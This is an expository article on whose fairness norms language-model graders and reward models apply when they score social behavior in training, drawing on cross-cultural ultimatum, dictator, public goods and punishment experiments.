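# Whose fairness norms a language model applies when it grades social behavior

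## What it means for a language model to grade social behavior

A language model grades social behavior when it reads a record of how someone negotiated, shared or cooperated and returns a score. Developers use these scores to train other AI systems, here called *agents*, which learn to do more of whatever scores well. Fairness is harder to grade than arithmetic because groups of people disagree about what fairness requires. A *fairness norm* is a group's shared standard for how to divide gains and how to treat people who violate the standard.

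Suppose an agent and a counterpart can split 100 units of money if they agree on the shares. The counterpart makes a final offer of 30 for the agent and 70 for itself. The agent rejects it, so both get nothing. A *grader*, a language model whose judgment of an agent's behavior becomes a score, then receives the transcript and must judge whether the agent behaved well.

The answer depends on how low an offer must be before a person may reasonably refuse it, and the transcript does not specify this. If only the agent's own earnings matter, the rejection was a mistake that lost the agent 30. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) trained agents to answer offers like this one on behalf of different users: a student who refuses anything below 30 percent, a wealthier person who refuses anything below 60 percent, and a user who refuses every split except an equal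 one. The student would have accepted the 30, and the other two would have refused it. Kwon and colleagues stipulated these preferences, but measured preferences also vary. *Cognitive process underlying ultimatum game* puts the usual point of refusal at 30 percent, and *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability* puts it at 40. In *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005) found that the Quichua of Ecuador and the Tsimane of Bolivia accepted every offer they received, although roughly half of those offers were at or below 30 percent.

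### How a judgment becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent plays an episode, such as one complete negotiation, and a *reward function* assigns a number to its behavior. A learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's internal parameters to make higher-scoring behavior more probable, and the cycle repeats. Kwon and colleagues ran 10,000 training steps to produce an agent that accepts or rejects offers. In the basic setup, the algorithm adjusts the agent using only the score, which doesn't include the reasons behind it or indicate whose standard produced it.

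Two graders that use different values for that number can train agents to behave in opposite ways, even if they read identical transcripts. Suppose the agent rejects an offer of 30 with probability *p*, and earns a reward of 1 when its reply matches the grader's standard and 0 otherwise. Its expected reward is *p* under the wealthier person's standard, so training pushes *p* toward 1. Under the student's standard it is 1 − *p*, so training pushes *p* toward 0.

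Developers get a numerical grade from a language model in two main ways. One is to prompt an existing model. In the design by Kwon and colleagues, the prompt contains a task description, the user's examples or description of the desired behavior, a text account of what the agent did, and a question asking whether that behavior fits the user's objective. A short program converts the reply into 1 or 0. The user's examples or description set the standard for the grade.

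If the grading instructions don't specify what counts as good social behavior, the standard has to come from the model. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) includes a baseline that comes close to this. A frozen copy of the model from the start of training judges each answer on its own, without reference answers. A "Yes" earns 1 and anything else earns 0. The judge's standard for a good answer to a social question therefore comes mostly from what the model learned before this training began.

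Instructions can also be very specific. *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive* (2025) gives the prompt for a grader of calls in which a travel platform's representative asks hotels for lower room prices. The score starts at zero and can only fall. The representative loses 20 points for going beyond the role, for instance by contacting third parties. The prompt also includes the platform's aim for the calls, which is to get cheaper rooms for its users.

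According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), prompted graders typically apply implicit criteria, and a rubric makes them explicit as a written list. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the grader scores the criteria and a formula combines the results into a single reward. A rubric helps with fairness only to the extent that its criteria are concrete. Anyone can check whether the representative contacted a third party, but a criterion about whether the agent divided the gains fairly still leaves the grader to decide whether 30 of 100 is fair.

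The other way is to train a *reward model*, a model that learns from human or AI preferences to output a score for a response. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common recipe. Judges compare two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The developer adds a small output layer to a language model so that it produces one number *r* per response, and fits the numbers to the choices with the Bradley-Terry formula:

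$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Only the difference between the scores matters. If 73 percent of the judges prefer accepting the 30 to rejecting it, the best-fitting score for acceptance is about 1 point higher than the score for rejection. If half the judges always prefer acceptance and half always prefer rejection, the best-fitting difference is zero, and the reward model scores the two choices equally even though every judge had a firm view. The mix of judges is therefore part of the standard, even though no one has written it down.

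The two methods are often used in sequence. In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) prompted a large model to score each utterance in simulated social dialogues on seven dimensions, including following social rules. They explored combinations of these dimensions as labels for a reward model. *SAVOIR* (2026) likewise trains a reward model to predict scores for single utterances. A reward model trained as in *Sotopia-RL* inherits the prompted model's standard, but someone who inspects only the reward model will find no instruction that states it.

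### Four games for studying fairness

Real negotiations mix fairness with bluffing, reputation and outside options, so economists study fairness with simple games that leave most of that out. Four of these games recur in the evidence on differences between societies. In each, it is clear what a player would do if they cared only about their own money and expected the same of everyone else.

| Game | Rules | Purely self-interested play |
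|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum game | A proposer offers a split of a sum. The responder accepts it, or rejects it and both get nothing. | The responder accepts any positive amount. The proposer offers the smallest one possible. |
| Dictator game | One player divides a sum. The other has no say. | The divider keeps everything. |
| Public goods game | Each player chooses how much to give to a common fund. The experimenter enlarges the fund and shares it equally. | Every player gives nothing. |
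| Third-party punishment game | One player divides a sum with another. An observer may pay to reduce the divider's earnings. | The observer never pays. The divider keeps everything. |

In the case of the 30, the agent is the responder in an ultimatum game. A responder's *rejection threshold* is the smallest share they accept. If they refuse 30, we know only that their threshold is higher than 30. Even a full set of replies may not fit a single threshold. In experiments by Henrich and colleagues, the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea refused offers above half about as often as offers below half.

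Comparing the ultimatum and dictator games helps separate a sense of fairness from fear of refusal. A proposer who offers 45 percent in the ultimatum game may think that is fair, or may think 20 percent is fair but fear a refusal. The dictator game removes this fear because the recipient can't refuse. Henrich and colleagues report that university students offer 40 to 45 percent on average in the ultimatum game but usually give only 20 to 30 percent in the dictator game, so a good part of what looks like generosity in bargaining seems to be caution. A grader that has only seen accepted deals could easily mistake caution for generosity.

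The public goods game sets individual gain against group gain. *Social Norms Human Cooperation* explains that when *n* players give to a fund that the experimenter multiplies by *b* and splits equally, each unit given returns *b*/*n* to the giver. The experimenter chooses a *b* between 1 and *n*. If four players hold 20 units each and the fund doubles, each unit given returns half a unit to its giver. If everyone gives everything, each ends with 40, and if no one gives, each ends with 20. But if one player keeps their 20 while the other three give everything, that player ends with 50 and the others with 30. Norms can differ on whether that player behaved badly and whether the others may punish them.

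The third-party punishment game puts an observer in a position much like a grader's. In one version, the divider has 10 units, the observer has 5, and each unit the observer spends takes 3 from the divider. An observer who spends 1 unit to punish a divider who kept all 10 gives up a fifth of their money over a division that did not affect them, which is fairly strong evidence that they hold a norm against it. A grader gives up nothing when it gives a low score, so its scores show what it marks down but are less informative than the observer's choice.

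### Behavior, expectation and approval

A society's "fairness norm" could mean how people act, how they believe others act, or how they think everyone ought to act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) warns against equating norms with observable behavior or with people's beliefs about what is right. It sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people follow a social norm on condition that they believe enough others follow it and that enough others expect them to follow it.

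These differ in practice. In one survey that the encyclopedia describes, every landlord said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but on average they guessed that only half of other landlords would. In an experiment with the dictator game, Bicchieri and Erte Xiao told some players what earlier players had done and what earlier players had said one should do. When the two messages conflicted, only the information about what others had done changed how much players gave.

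*Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development* (House, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap between how people behave and what they approve of, which bears directly on graders. Adults in eight societies chose between keeping two rewards and giving one of them to an anonymous person. In seven of the societies, the researchers then played two recorded messages, one saying it was right to share and the other saying it was right to keep both rewards, and asked which was more correct. About half of the adults shared in both Phoenix in the United States and Pune in India. About half of the adults in Pune also judged the pro-sharing message more correct, but adults in Phoenix chose that message much more often than they shared.

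A grader that matched how residents behave would score sharing and keeping about equally in both cities. One that matched what residents approve of would still score them about equally in Pune but would favor sharing in Phoenix, where it would mark down about half of the people whose norm it matched. A grader could also match what residents think their neighbors do, but House and colleagues did not ask about that. They acknowledge that their question leaves unclear whether a person who calls a message "more correct" is reporting a private conviction or a rule they think the whole community holds.

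A language model's training text contains accounts of what people did, talk about what people usually do, and a great deal of advice on what they should do, and it isn't obvious which of these the model would pick up. A finding that a grader "matches" some country therefore means little unless we know what the researchers measured there.

### Resembling a norm and imposing it

Two questions follow. Which group's fairness norm does a grader's score resemble? And how would anyone find out?

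The claim that a grader *resembles* a society is about the pattern of its scores. Suppose a grader approves of refusing an offer of 30 but not an offer of 45. If most people in society A also switch from refusing to accepting somewhere in that range, while most people in society B would accept 30, then the grader resembles A on this point. Checking this requires a set of transcripts, the grader's scores and comparable data from people, but it doesn't require training an agent.

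*Imposes* is a stronger claim because it also requires that the score shape behavior toward people who hold another norm. Suppose a company uses this grader to train a purchasing agent and then sends the agent to bargain in B. The agent walks away from offers that people there consider ordinary, so sellers who want its business have to adapt to a fairness standard that their own society does not hold. If researchers only recorded the grader's scores in a spreadsheet, the grader would resemble A just as much but would impose nothing on B.

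Critics of AI evaluation often have the stronger claim, imposition, in mind. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies the philosopher Iris Marion Young's notion of cultural imperialism, in which a dominant group establishes its own experience and culture as the norm, to the tests that developers use to compare AI systems. It argues that a local, value-laden measure gains general authority once everyone has to do well on it. A measure that resembles one group's norms could plausibly come to impose them in this way, especially when it is used as a reward, because training changes the agent to fit the measure. Whether this happens in a particular case is an empirical question that depends on what the agent learned and whom it deals with.

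Some experimental evidence suggests that a model's defaults can change what people do. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024) reports a study in which 118 Indian and American participants wrote short texts, some with inline suggestions from an AI model. The suggestions moved the Indian participants toward Western writing patterns. The study concerned prose style and did not involve grading or dividing money, so it supports this general effect more than it supports any claim about fairness.

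People may also apply a different norm to a machine than to each other. Responders refuse low offers much less often when they believe a computer made them, according to *An evaluation of the Ultimatum Game as a measure of irritability*. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* compared decisions toward human and AI partners in five games, including the ultimatum game, and found that people facing an AI made choices that lowered payoffs in all five. A grader could therefore match how people in B treat one another and still misjudge what they would accept from an AI agent.

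## Field experiments on fair offers in different societies

Until the late 1990s, nearly everyone who had played the ultimatum game in an experiment was a university student, and students played it in much the same way. According to Henrich and colleagues, students offered 40 to 45 percent on average, equal splits were almost always the most common offer, and responders rejected offers of 20 percent about half the time. Higher stakes changed little, and some American responders still rejected $80 out of $400.

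Among players like these, a near-equal offer also earns the proposer more than a low one. If responders accept a share *x* with probability *a*(*x*), a proposer who offers *x* keeps (1 − *x*) × *a*(*x*) of the sum on average. An offer of 20 percent, accepted half the time, earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40 of the sum, less than the 0.50 from an equal split that everyone accepts. A grader that rewards equal splits and approves of refusing 20 percent would fit this population well. Whether it would fit other people depends on how far the students' habits extend beyond universities.

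### Four cities and the Machiguenga

In 1991 Alvin Roth and colleagues published a comparison of bargaining among students in Pittsburgh, Ljubljana, Jerusalem and Tokyo, with 27 to 30 pairs in each city. In the first round, the average offer was 45 percent in Pittsburgh and 36 percent in Jerusalem, and responders rejected 22 percent of offers in Pittsburgh and 33 percent in Jerusalem. Despite such differences, Henrich and Smith (2004), who reprint these figures in *Comparative Experimental Evidence from Machiguenga, Mapuche, Huinca, and American Populations*, recall that studies like this one led researchers to believe that people everywhere had similar notions of fairness.

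In 1996, Joseph Henrich ran the game with the Machiguenga, who farm, hunt and fish in the Peruvian Amazon, and the results contradicted the belief in a common pattern. The sum was 20 soles, about 2.3 days' pay from the logging and oil companies that sometimes hire there. Henrich explained the rules in Spanish, a bilingual schoolteacher explained them again in Machiguenga, and each player had to answer practice questions before playing. Henrich excluded several people who still could not answer after half an hour. The 21 proposers offered 26 percent on average, and their most common offer was 15 percent. Responders rejected only one offer, although ten were for 20 percent or less.

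Henrich then repeated the experiment with anthropology graduate students at the University of California, Los Angeles. He used the same script and examples, set the sum at $160, which again equaled about 2.3 days' pay, and chose a department with about as many adults as the Machiguenga community. These students offered 48 percent on average. The stake, the script and the experimenter therefore can't easily explain the gap, though the two groups still differed in schooling and much else.

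Henrich also ran the game with the Mapuche, small farmers in southern Chile, who offered 34 percent on average. This was close to the Jerusalem students' average, and Henrich and Smith found no significant difference between the two sets of offers (*p* = 0.91). But the Mapuche responders rejected two of their twelve lowest offers, while the Jerusalem students rejected five of seven. Comparing only the offers would have suggested that the two groups shared a norm.

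### Fifteen small-scale societies

*Overview and Synthesis* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2004) describes a project that tested whether the Machiguenga result was a fluke. Ten anthropologists, an economist and a psychologist ran the ultimatum game in 15 small-scale societies, in 12 countries by the paper's count. Three of the societies lived mainly by foraging, six by slash-and-burn gardening, four by nomadic herding and two by settled farming. The team chose some because they resembled the Machiguenga and others because they did not. Each player played once with an anonymous partner, dividing a sum worth at least a day's local wages.

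In all, 564 pairs played. The table gives the results that Henrich and colleagues report for nine of the societies.

| Society | Pairs | Mean offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected | Offers of 20% or less rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamalera (Indonesia) | 19 | 57% | 50% | 4 of 20* | 3 of 8* |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 51 | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 | 0 of 2 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 56 | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 | No such offers |
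| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 30 | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 | 1 of 1 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 25 | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 | 3 of 6 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 70 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 | 0 of 5 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 55 | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 | 9 of 21 |
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 21 | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 | 1 of 10 |
| Quichua (Ecuador) | 15 | 25% | 25% | 0 of 14 | 0 of 3 |

*In Lamalera the experimenter showed responders made-up offers, which averaged 30 percent.

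Mean offers in the article's table range from 25 percent among the Quichua to 57 percent in Lamalera. (The text gives 26 and 58.) Proposers in no society commonly made the purely self-interested offer, the smallest possible amount. Responders came closer to self-interest, accepting nearly every offer in about half of the societies, though in some of these, such as the Aché, hardly anyone received a low offer.

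### Why a single scale of fairness fails

How these societies rank on fairness depends on whether fairness means making large offers or rejecting low ones. The Aché and the Hadza both have a foraging tradition. The Aché made much larger offers, but the Hadza were more willing to reject low ones, turning down 43 percent of offers at or below 20 percent.

Everyday life in the two societies differs in a similar way. Aché hunters often leave their catch outside the camp for others to find, and they forgo their own share when the camp divides the meat. The Hadza also share meat widely, but they complain about it, and hunters sometimes wait for nightfall to sneak their catch home. According to Henrich and colleagues, the Hadza share because they fear gossip and exclusion if they don't. Results from the dictator game support this account. Hadza dividers gave 20 percent, which is 60 percent of what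 Hadza proposers offered in the ultimatum game. For the Tsimane the figures were 32 percent and 86 percent, so the threat of refusal seems to have mattered less to them.

The Tsimane and Quichua accepted every offer, and they may consider a quarter of the sum a fair share. In their reply to critics, Henrich and colleagues suggest instead that people have no reason to give up free money if the game doesn't remind them of any situation their norms cover. If so, accepting a low offer is weak evidence that the responder thinks it fair. Tsimane proposers most often offered half the sum, even though nobody refused an offer in 70 games. A grader built to match Tsimane acceptances might therefore approve of stingy offers that the Tsimane never endorsed.

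The Au and Gnau are the hardest to place on a single scale from stingy to generous. Many of their proposers offered more than half, and responders often rejected these offers, even though accepting would have given them the larger share. Gift customs in these villages and elsewhere in Melanesia help explain the refusals. Accepting a gift, even one nobody asked for, creates a strong obligation to repay it. Unpaid debts accumulate and lower the receiver's standing, and the giver can demand repayment at a bad time or in an unwelcome form, such as political support. People therefore often refuse very large gifts.

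Since the game was anonymous and players met only once, no proposer could have collected on such a debt. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people who grow up with these obligations acquire values or expectations that they carry into the game. In a commentary printed with the article, the anthropologists Roger Sullivan and Henry Lyle doubt that the game was anonymous, because secrets are hard to keep in a small village. A responder may therefore have worried about an actual debt. Nobody varied the gift obligation experimentally, so both accounts are interpretations. Either one would give a responder a sensible reason to reject an offer of 60 percent, and a grader that considers only the size of the share would mark that refusal as a mistake.

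### Markets, cooperation and individual traits

The researchers also used two measures to try to explain why average offers differed between societies. *Payoffs to cooperation* ranks societies by how much their economic life depends on working with people outside the immediate family. It is lowest for groups such as the Machiguenga, whose families can provide for themselves, and highest for the whale hunters of Lamalera, who need large crews. *Aggregate market integration* averages three rankings: how often people buy and sell, how large their settlements are, and how much decision-making happens above the household.

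To produce most of these rankings, the field researchers stood in a line and compared their societies with those of their neighbors, swapping places until nobody needed to move. Henrich and colleagues then fitted this equation to the average offers, with *PC* for payoffs to cooperation and *AMI* for aggregate market integration:

$$\text{mean offer} = 0.261 + 0.021 \times PC + 0.012 \times AMI$$

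Both coefficients are statistically significant (*p* = 0.011 and 0.027), and a difference of one standard deviation in either measure is associated with a difference of about half a standard deviation in the mean offer. Together, the two measures explain 47 percent of the variation in mean offers between societies, adjusted for the number of variables. Lamalera scores 7 and 9 on the measures, and its predicted mean offer is 52 percent, compared with an actual 57 percent. The Machiguenga score 1 and 4.5, and their predicted mean offer is 34 percent, compared with an actual 26 percent.

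The equation is inaccurate for the Quichua and the Achuar, who live in the same community in Ecuador. Their scores are almost identical, so it predicts offers of about 31 percent for both, but the Quichua offered 25 percent and the Achuar 43 percent.

The equation also warrants some care because it rests on 15 societies and on subjective rankings. The 2005 article ranks the Shona of Zimbabwe at 1 for payoffs to cooperation, while the 2004 overview ranks them at 5, so one of the two is presumably a misprint. Henrich and colleagues checked that swapping neighboring ranks doesn't change the result, but that check doesn't cover a shift of four places. They also say they can't tell which way the causation runs. Trade might teach people to deal fairly with strangers, or people who already do so might take to trade more easily.

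The traits of individual players explained much less. Across the whole sample, a proposer's sex, age, schooling and relative wealth did not predict their offer once the analysis controlled for differences between groups. A few traits did predict offers within particular societies. Tsimane men offered somewhat more than Tsimane women, and Orma who worked for wages offered more than those who did not, though wage work made no significant difference in six other societies.

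Markets matter for societies but not for the individuals in them, which seems odd. Henrich and colleagues' explanation is that people learn most of their social behavior by imitating those around them. If a few successful traders set the example, everyone may change their behavior, even people who never go to market.

Group membership predicted individual offers better than any individual trait the team measured, but it accounted for only about 12 percent of the variation, so most of the variation was between people in the same society. Mapuche offers, for example, ranged from 5 to 65 percent, with clusters at 15, 33 and 50. A grader that applied "the Mapuche norm" would be applying an average that many Mapuche don't follow.

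### Differences within and between countries

Even within a country, people who live side by side can play very differently. The Quichua and Achuar intermarry and interact constantly. The experimenter paired them at random, so proposers from both groups faced the same chance of refusal, but the Achuar still offered 18 points more. In Chile, the Mapuche gave about a third of their money to the common fund in a public goods game, while their non-Mapuche neighbors, whom they call Huinca, gave 58 percent. Among the Tsimane, a person's village was the best predictor of their offer.

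Several examples come from Tanzania. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 percent on average and those in the smaller camps 27 percent, even though people move freely between camps. Sangu farmers and herders made similar offers, and people often switch between farming and herding, but the farmers rejected five of 20 offers and the herders only one of 20. Brian Paciotti and Craig Hadley (2003) compared two neighboring ethnic groups, and the anthropologist Richard Sosis, in another of the commentaries, cites their work as evidence that local institutions and daily activities affect how people play.

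Torguud Mongols and Kazakhs in Mongolia made similar offers despite their very different histories. The Au and Gnau share an unusual pattern of play, although they speak mutually unintelligible languages. Borders and languages do not reliably mark where one fairness norm ends and another begins.

Comparisons between whole countries do find differences. In 2004 Hessel Oosterbeek and colleagues pooled ultimatum game results from 37 published articles, covering richer and poorer countries. Randolph Grace and Simon Kemp report in their commentary that responders' rejection rates varied more between countries than offers did. Offers varied with an independent measure of respect for authority.

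Grace and Kemp then compared these results with public spending on health and pensions. Responders rejected more offers in countries that spent a larger share of national income this way (*r* = 0.51). People there may be used to better treatment, or may be able to afford to refuse because they have a welfare system to fall back on. Grace and Kemp concede that they could have explained the opposite result too, and they did not control for differences in how researchers had run the games.

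### What the games measure

These results matter for graders only if the games reveal something about fairness. One doubt is that proposers may make high offers just to avoid being refused. Henrich and colleagues calculated the offer that would have earned proposers the most money in each society, given how responders there behaved. Average offers were above that level in every society where the calculation was possible, and clearly above it in about half.

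Ordinary dislike of risk can't explain the gap. Even among the Shona, the least extreme case, a player would have to be so cautious that four cents for certain seemed as good as a 50 percent chance of nine dollars. Pessimism explains the gap better. Proposers did not know how responders would behave, and in six societies the average offer was just above the level that would have been best under the most pessimistic assumptions the data allowed. Among the Machiguenga, the two figures were 26 and 25 percent. These proposers may simply have offered enough to be safe. The dictator game would help settle this, but the team ran it in only three societies.

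The evidence on what responders reject is thinner than the evidence on offers. Henrich and colleagues defend their sample sizes, which averaged 38 pairs against 29 in the study by Roth and colleagues, and they found that giving less weight to small samples hardly changed the regression. That defense is reasonable for the figures on offers, but real offers of 20 percent or less were rare in most places. Responders received ten or more of them only among the Hadza, Shona, Mapuche and Machiguenga. Henrich and colleagues acknowledge that they have little confidence in their estimates of what people would reject, which a grader needs to judge an agent that walks away from a deal.

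#### Differences in procedure

The researchers ran the game in different ways. In Lamalera they used packs of cigarettes instead of money, to avoid the appearance of gambling. With the Aché, the experimenter compared the game to the way hunters divide the fat of an animal. Sosis ranked the societies by average offer and found that offers tended to be higher where researchers paid players for showing up, explained the rules to a group, or let people talk while they waited. He had seen a similar effect in one of his own experiments, where students who ate together beforehand because the pizza arrived early trusted each other more than students in the other sessions did.

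Henrich and colleagues reply that Sosis left out the Los Angeles students, who received their instructions individually and still offered 48 percent. Half of the Machiguenga had waited together and half had not, and waiting together made no difference. They also cite cases where one experimenter used the same procedure in different societies and got different results, as with the Quichua and Achuar. These points seem a good answer to the idea that procedure produced the whole pattern, though they can't rule out an effect on particular societies.

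The economist Vernon Smith objected more generally that no experiment is free of context, because players interpret an unfamiliar game through what they remember. In his own studies with American undergraduates, average offers ranged from 27.8 to 44.1 percent, depending on whether the proposer had earned the role and whether the instructions described the game as a sale. That 16-point range within one population is about half the difference between the Quichua and Lamalera averages. Henrich and colleagues answer that experimenters designed those changes to have a large effect, and that nobody in the field had accidentally made players compete for the proposer's role. But players in different places may also interpret the same game through different experiences.

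When the Orma heard the rules of the public goods game, they called it "the harambee game", after the *harambee*, a local collection for projects such as a school or a road. They gave 58 percent on average, and richer Orma gave more, as richer households are expected to do in a real harambee. They did not see the ultimatum game as a harambee, and wealth made no difference to their offers in it. They seem to have been following a norm specific to harambees rather than a general taste for generosity.

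In most societies, though, players did not spontaneously connect the games to anything in their lives. Henrich and colleagues say their findings don't strongly favor either general dispositions or norms tied to particular situations. A grader that used a society's ultimatum offers as its standard for every negotiation would be assuming that those offers reflect general dispositions.

#### Reputation and everyday generosity

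Gerd and Thalia Gigerenzer argued that the game has a third player, the experimenter, who provides the money and sees every choice. A proposer may want to look generous to the experimenter, and a responder may want to look tough or polite. Henrich and colleagues replied that the time a researcher had spent with a group, from one to 75 months, did not predict the group's offers. They added that players in small-scale societies usually knew the experimenter much better than students do, yet most of these groups offered less than students. If players were trying to impress the experimenter, one would expect higher offers.

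The anthropologist Eric Alden Smith questioned whether generosity in the game reflects generosity in everyday life. Hadza households share more food in small camps than in large ones, but they make lower offers in the game in small camps. Among the Aché, people who shared more food were not more generous in the games. Tsimane villages closer to town made lower offers, which is the opposite of what the market explanation would suggest.

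Henrich and colleagues argue that the causes of differences between groups need not cause differences within them. That could explain why individual Aché hunters' offers in the game don't match how they share food. It is a less convincing explanation for the Hadza camps and Tsimane villages, because these are themselves groups. The games do seem to reflect real differences between societies, but a society's average offer is a poor guide to how its people share food or what they think is a fair share.

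### Later rounds of the experiment

The same team ran a second round of experiments to address the complaints about procedure. All the researchers used one script, which translators had checked by translating it back. They gathered players together, paid them for showing up, and always used money as the stakes. In their reply, Henrich and colleagues report average offers from 25 to 51 percent. The Hadza and Tsimane, whose first experiments had departed most from the new procedure, played much as they had before. The team's 2006 and 2010 papers built on this round with experiments that included observers who could punish.

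The second round also tested whether players were performing for the experimenter. In four places, the team ran dictator games in which even the experimenter could not tell who had given what. This changed behavior only in a small Missouri town, and by less than it does among students. People in many more societies refused very high offers, so the Au and Gnau are less exceptional than they first appeared. The same researchers returned to many of the same places, so these results are better evidence that the procedure was sound than that other teams would find the same thing.

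One follow-up suggests that a group's behavior can change within a few years. John Patton, who ran the games in Ecuador, had attributed the gap between the Achuar and the Quichua to the Achuar's more stable political coalitions. Eric Alden Smith reports that, in Patton's later data, the Quichua coalition had become the more stable of the two, and the groups' relative generosity in the game had shifted accordingly. The 43 and 25 percent in the original study may therefore reflect political conditions in one village at the time more than a lasting difference between two cultures.

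## Experiments on punishment and deserved inequality across societies

A grader judges a division that did not affect it, like the observer in the third-party punishment game and unlike a responder who defends their own share by refusing a low offer. Three research projects have measured what people in many societies do when they can punish others or change how much others receive.

### Willingness to punish in fifteen populations

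The first round of field experiments produced too few low offers to show what people would refuse. Henrich, McElreath and colleagues (2006) report a second round in *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, with 1,762 adults in 15 populations on five continents. This time, responders in the ultimatum game decided in advance whether to accept each possible offer, from nothing to the whole sum in steps of 10 percent, and these decisions were binding. Every responder therefore had to decide on an offer of 10 percent, even if no proposer made one.

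Observers in the third-party punishment game also decided in advance. They could pay a fifth of their money to take three times that amount from the divider. None of this money went to the recipient, so paying served only to punish the divider. The divider's sum was a day's local wage and the observer had half as much, so punishing cost a tenth of a day's pay.

In every population that played, fewer observers punished as the divider's gift rose from nothing to half, but the share who punished varied greatly between populations. Two-thirds of all observers paid to punish a divider who gave nothing. About 28 percent did among the Tsimane and the Hadza, compared with more than 90 percent among the Gusii and the Maragoli, two farming peoples in Kenya. Refusals in the ultimatum game varied about as much. In five populations, fewer than 15 percent of people would refuse an offer of 10 percent,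 while in four others more than 60 percent would.

The Hadza had refused many low offers in the first round, and Henrich and colleagues found much the same in the second. Yet most Hadza observers would not pay to punish someone who gave another person nothing. People who stand up for their own share don't necessarily police other people's. A grader that took Hadza refusals as its guide could therefore be much too severe about divisions between third parties. (It could also be too lenient if it took the observers as its guide, since some of them may have disapproved and simply preferred to keep their money.)

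Groups that are similarly generous can also punish differently. For *Fairness Without Punishment*, Henrich and Henrich ran the same games with villagers on Yasawa Island in Fiji and students at Emory University in Atlanta.

| | Yasawa | Emory |
|---|---|---|
| Mean offer, dictator game | 35% | 32% |
| Mean offer, ultimatum game | 39% | 41% |
| Mean offer, third-party punishment game | 27% | 27% |
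| Responders who would refuse an offer of nothing | 29% | 100% |
| Responders who would refuse an offer of 10% | 15% | Over 40% |

A responder who refuses an offer of zero loses no money, so a purely selfish responder has no reason to prefer either answer. If such responders chose at random, half would refuse, but the Yasawans refused significantly less often. Yasawan proposers risked little by making a low offer. To earn as much as possible, they would have offered 10 percent and kept 77 percent of the sum on average, yet their most common offer was half. A grader that scored only offers could apply one standard to both groups and do reasonably well, but a grader that also scored refusals would need a different standard for each group.

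People in small communities rarely deal anonymously with each other, so these results are limited evidence about everyday enforcement. The Psychologist reports a related point about the 2006 experiments from the evolutionary psychologist John Tooby, who noted that people in ancestral societies lived in small groups where everyone knew everyone, so anonymous punishment would have been rare or nonexistent. He was arguing against the claim that humans evolved to punish in this way, but his point also applies to present-day villages. A Hadza observer who won't pay to punish a stranger might still gossip about a neighbor or move to another camp.

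### Community size, markets and religion

Henrich (2010), in *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment*, tried to explain why the populations differed. The paper draws on the same round of experiments, with the Orma in place of the Emory students and 2,148 people in total, so it can help explain the 2006 results but does not independently confirm them.

According to the paper, larger communities should punish unfairness more because reputation is less effective in them. In a camp of 40 people, everyone soon learns who is stingy and can refuse to help that person later. In a town of several thousand, news about any one person spreads less reliably, so a norm of fairness survives only if many people are willing to punish unfair strangers even when doing so leaves them worse off.

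The data fit this prediction. For each person, Henrich took the lowest offer, up to half, that the person would leave unpunished, then estimated how this threshold changes with community size, holding constant eight other variables, including age, income and market integration. The most common predicted threshold is zero in a community of 50 people, where the person punishes nothing, and 50 percent in a community of 5,000, where the person punishes any offer below an equal split. The extreme cases also fit, with Hadza camps averaging 43 people and Gusii and Maragoli communities averaging about 4,000.

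Size doesn't account for everything, though. The Tsimane communities average 314 people and the Yasawan villages 109, but the Tsimane punished slightly less.

Offers rose with market integration instead. The first round had ranked societies' market integration subjectively, but this time the researchers measured it as the percentage of a household's calories that it buys rather than grows, hunts or catches. An increase of 20 percentage points went with offers about 2 to 3.4 points higher, depending on the game. Market integration did not predict how readily observers punished. Generosity and severity thus seem to vary separately across societies, and a single number for how "fair" a society is would combine the two.

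The result for religion is weaker. People who practiced Islam or Christianity offered 6 to 10 points more than people who did not in the dictator and ultimatum games, but not in the third-party game. The association between religion and offers disappeared when the analysis accounted for differences between continents. On average, 89 percent of the people in these populations belonged to one of the two religions, which left few others for comparison. Henrich calls any conclusion about religion tentative.

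### Punishment of people who cooperate

In the experiments described so far, people mostly punished those who gave too little. Some people also punish those who give generously. *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) found this among 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities, chosen to be similar in age and social class. The students played the public goods game in groups of four. Each player received 20 tokens per round, and each token given returned 0.4 tokens to every member of the group. A player who kept all 20 tokens was therefore always 12 tokens better off than if they had given them all.

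Groups played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. In the rounds with punishment, players saw how much each of the others had given and could then pay to reduce any of the others' earnings. Each token spent removed three from the target, as in the third-party game. Nobody learned who had punished them.

In Boston, this was enough to make freeloading unprofitable. When a player gave at least 11 tokens less than another player in the group, the other player spent an average of 2.74 tokens punishing them, which cost the freeloader about 8 tokens. If all three others reacted this way, the freeloader would lose about 25 tokens, twice the most anyone could gain by holding back.

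In other cities, generous players also had to fear punishment. *Antisocial punishment* means punishing someone who gave as much as the punisher or more. It occurred in every city, least in Boston and most in Muscat, followed by Athens and Riyadh. The table gives the average contribution, out of 20 tokens, in nine of the cities.

| City | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
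| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Chengdu | 8.0 | 13.9 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
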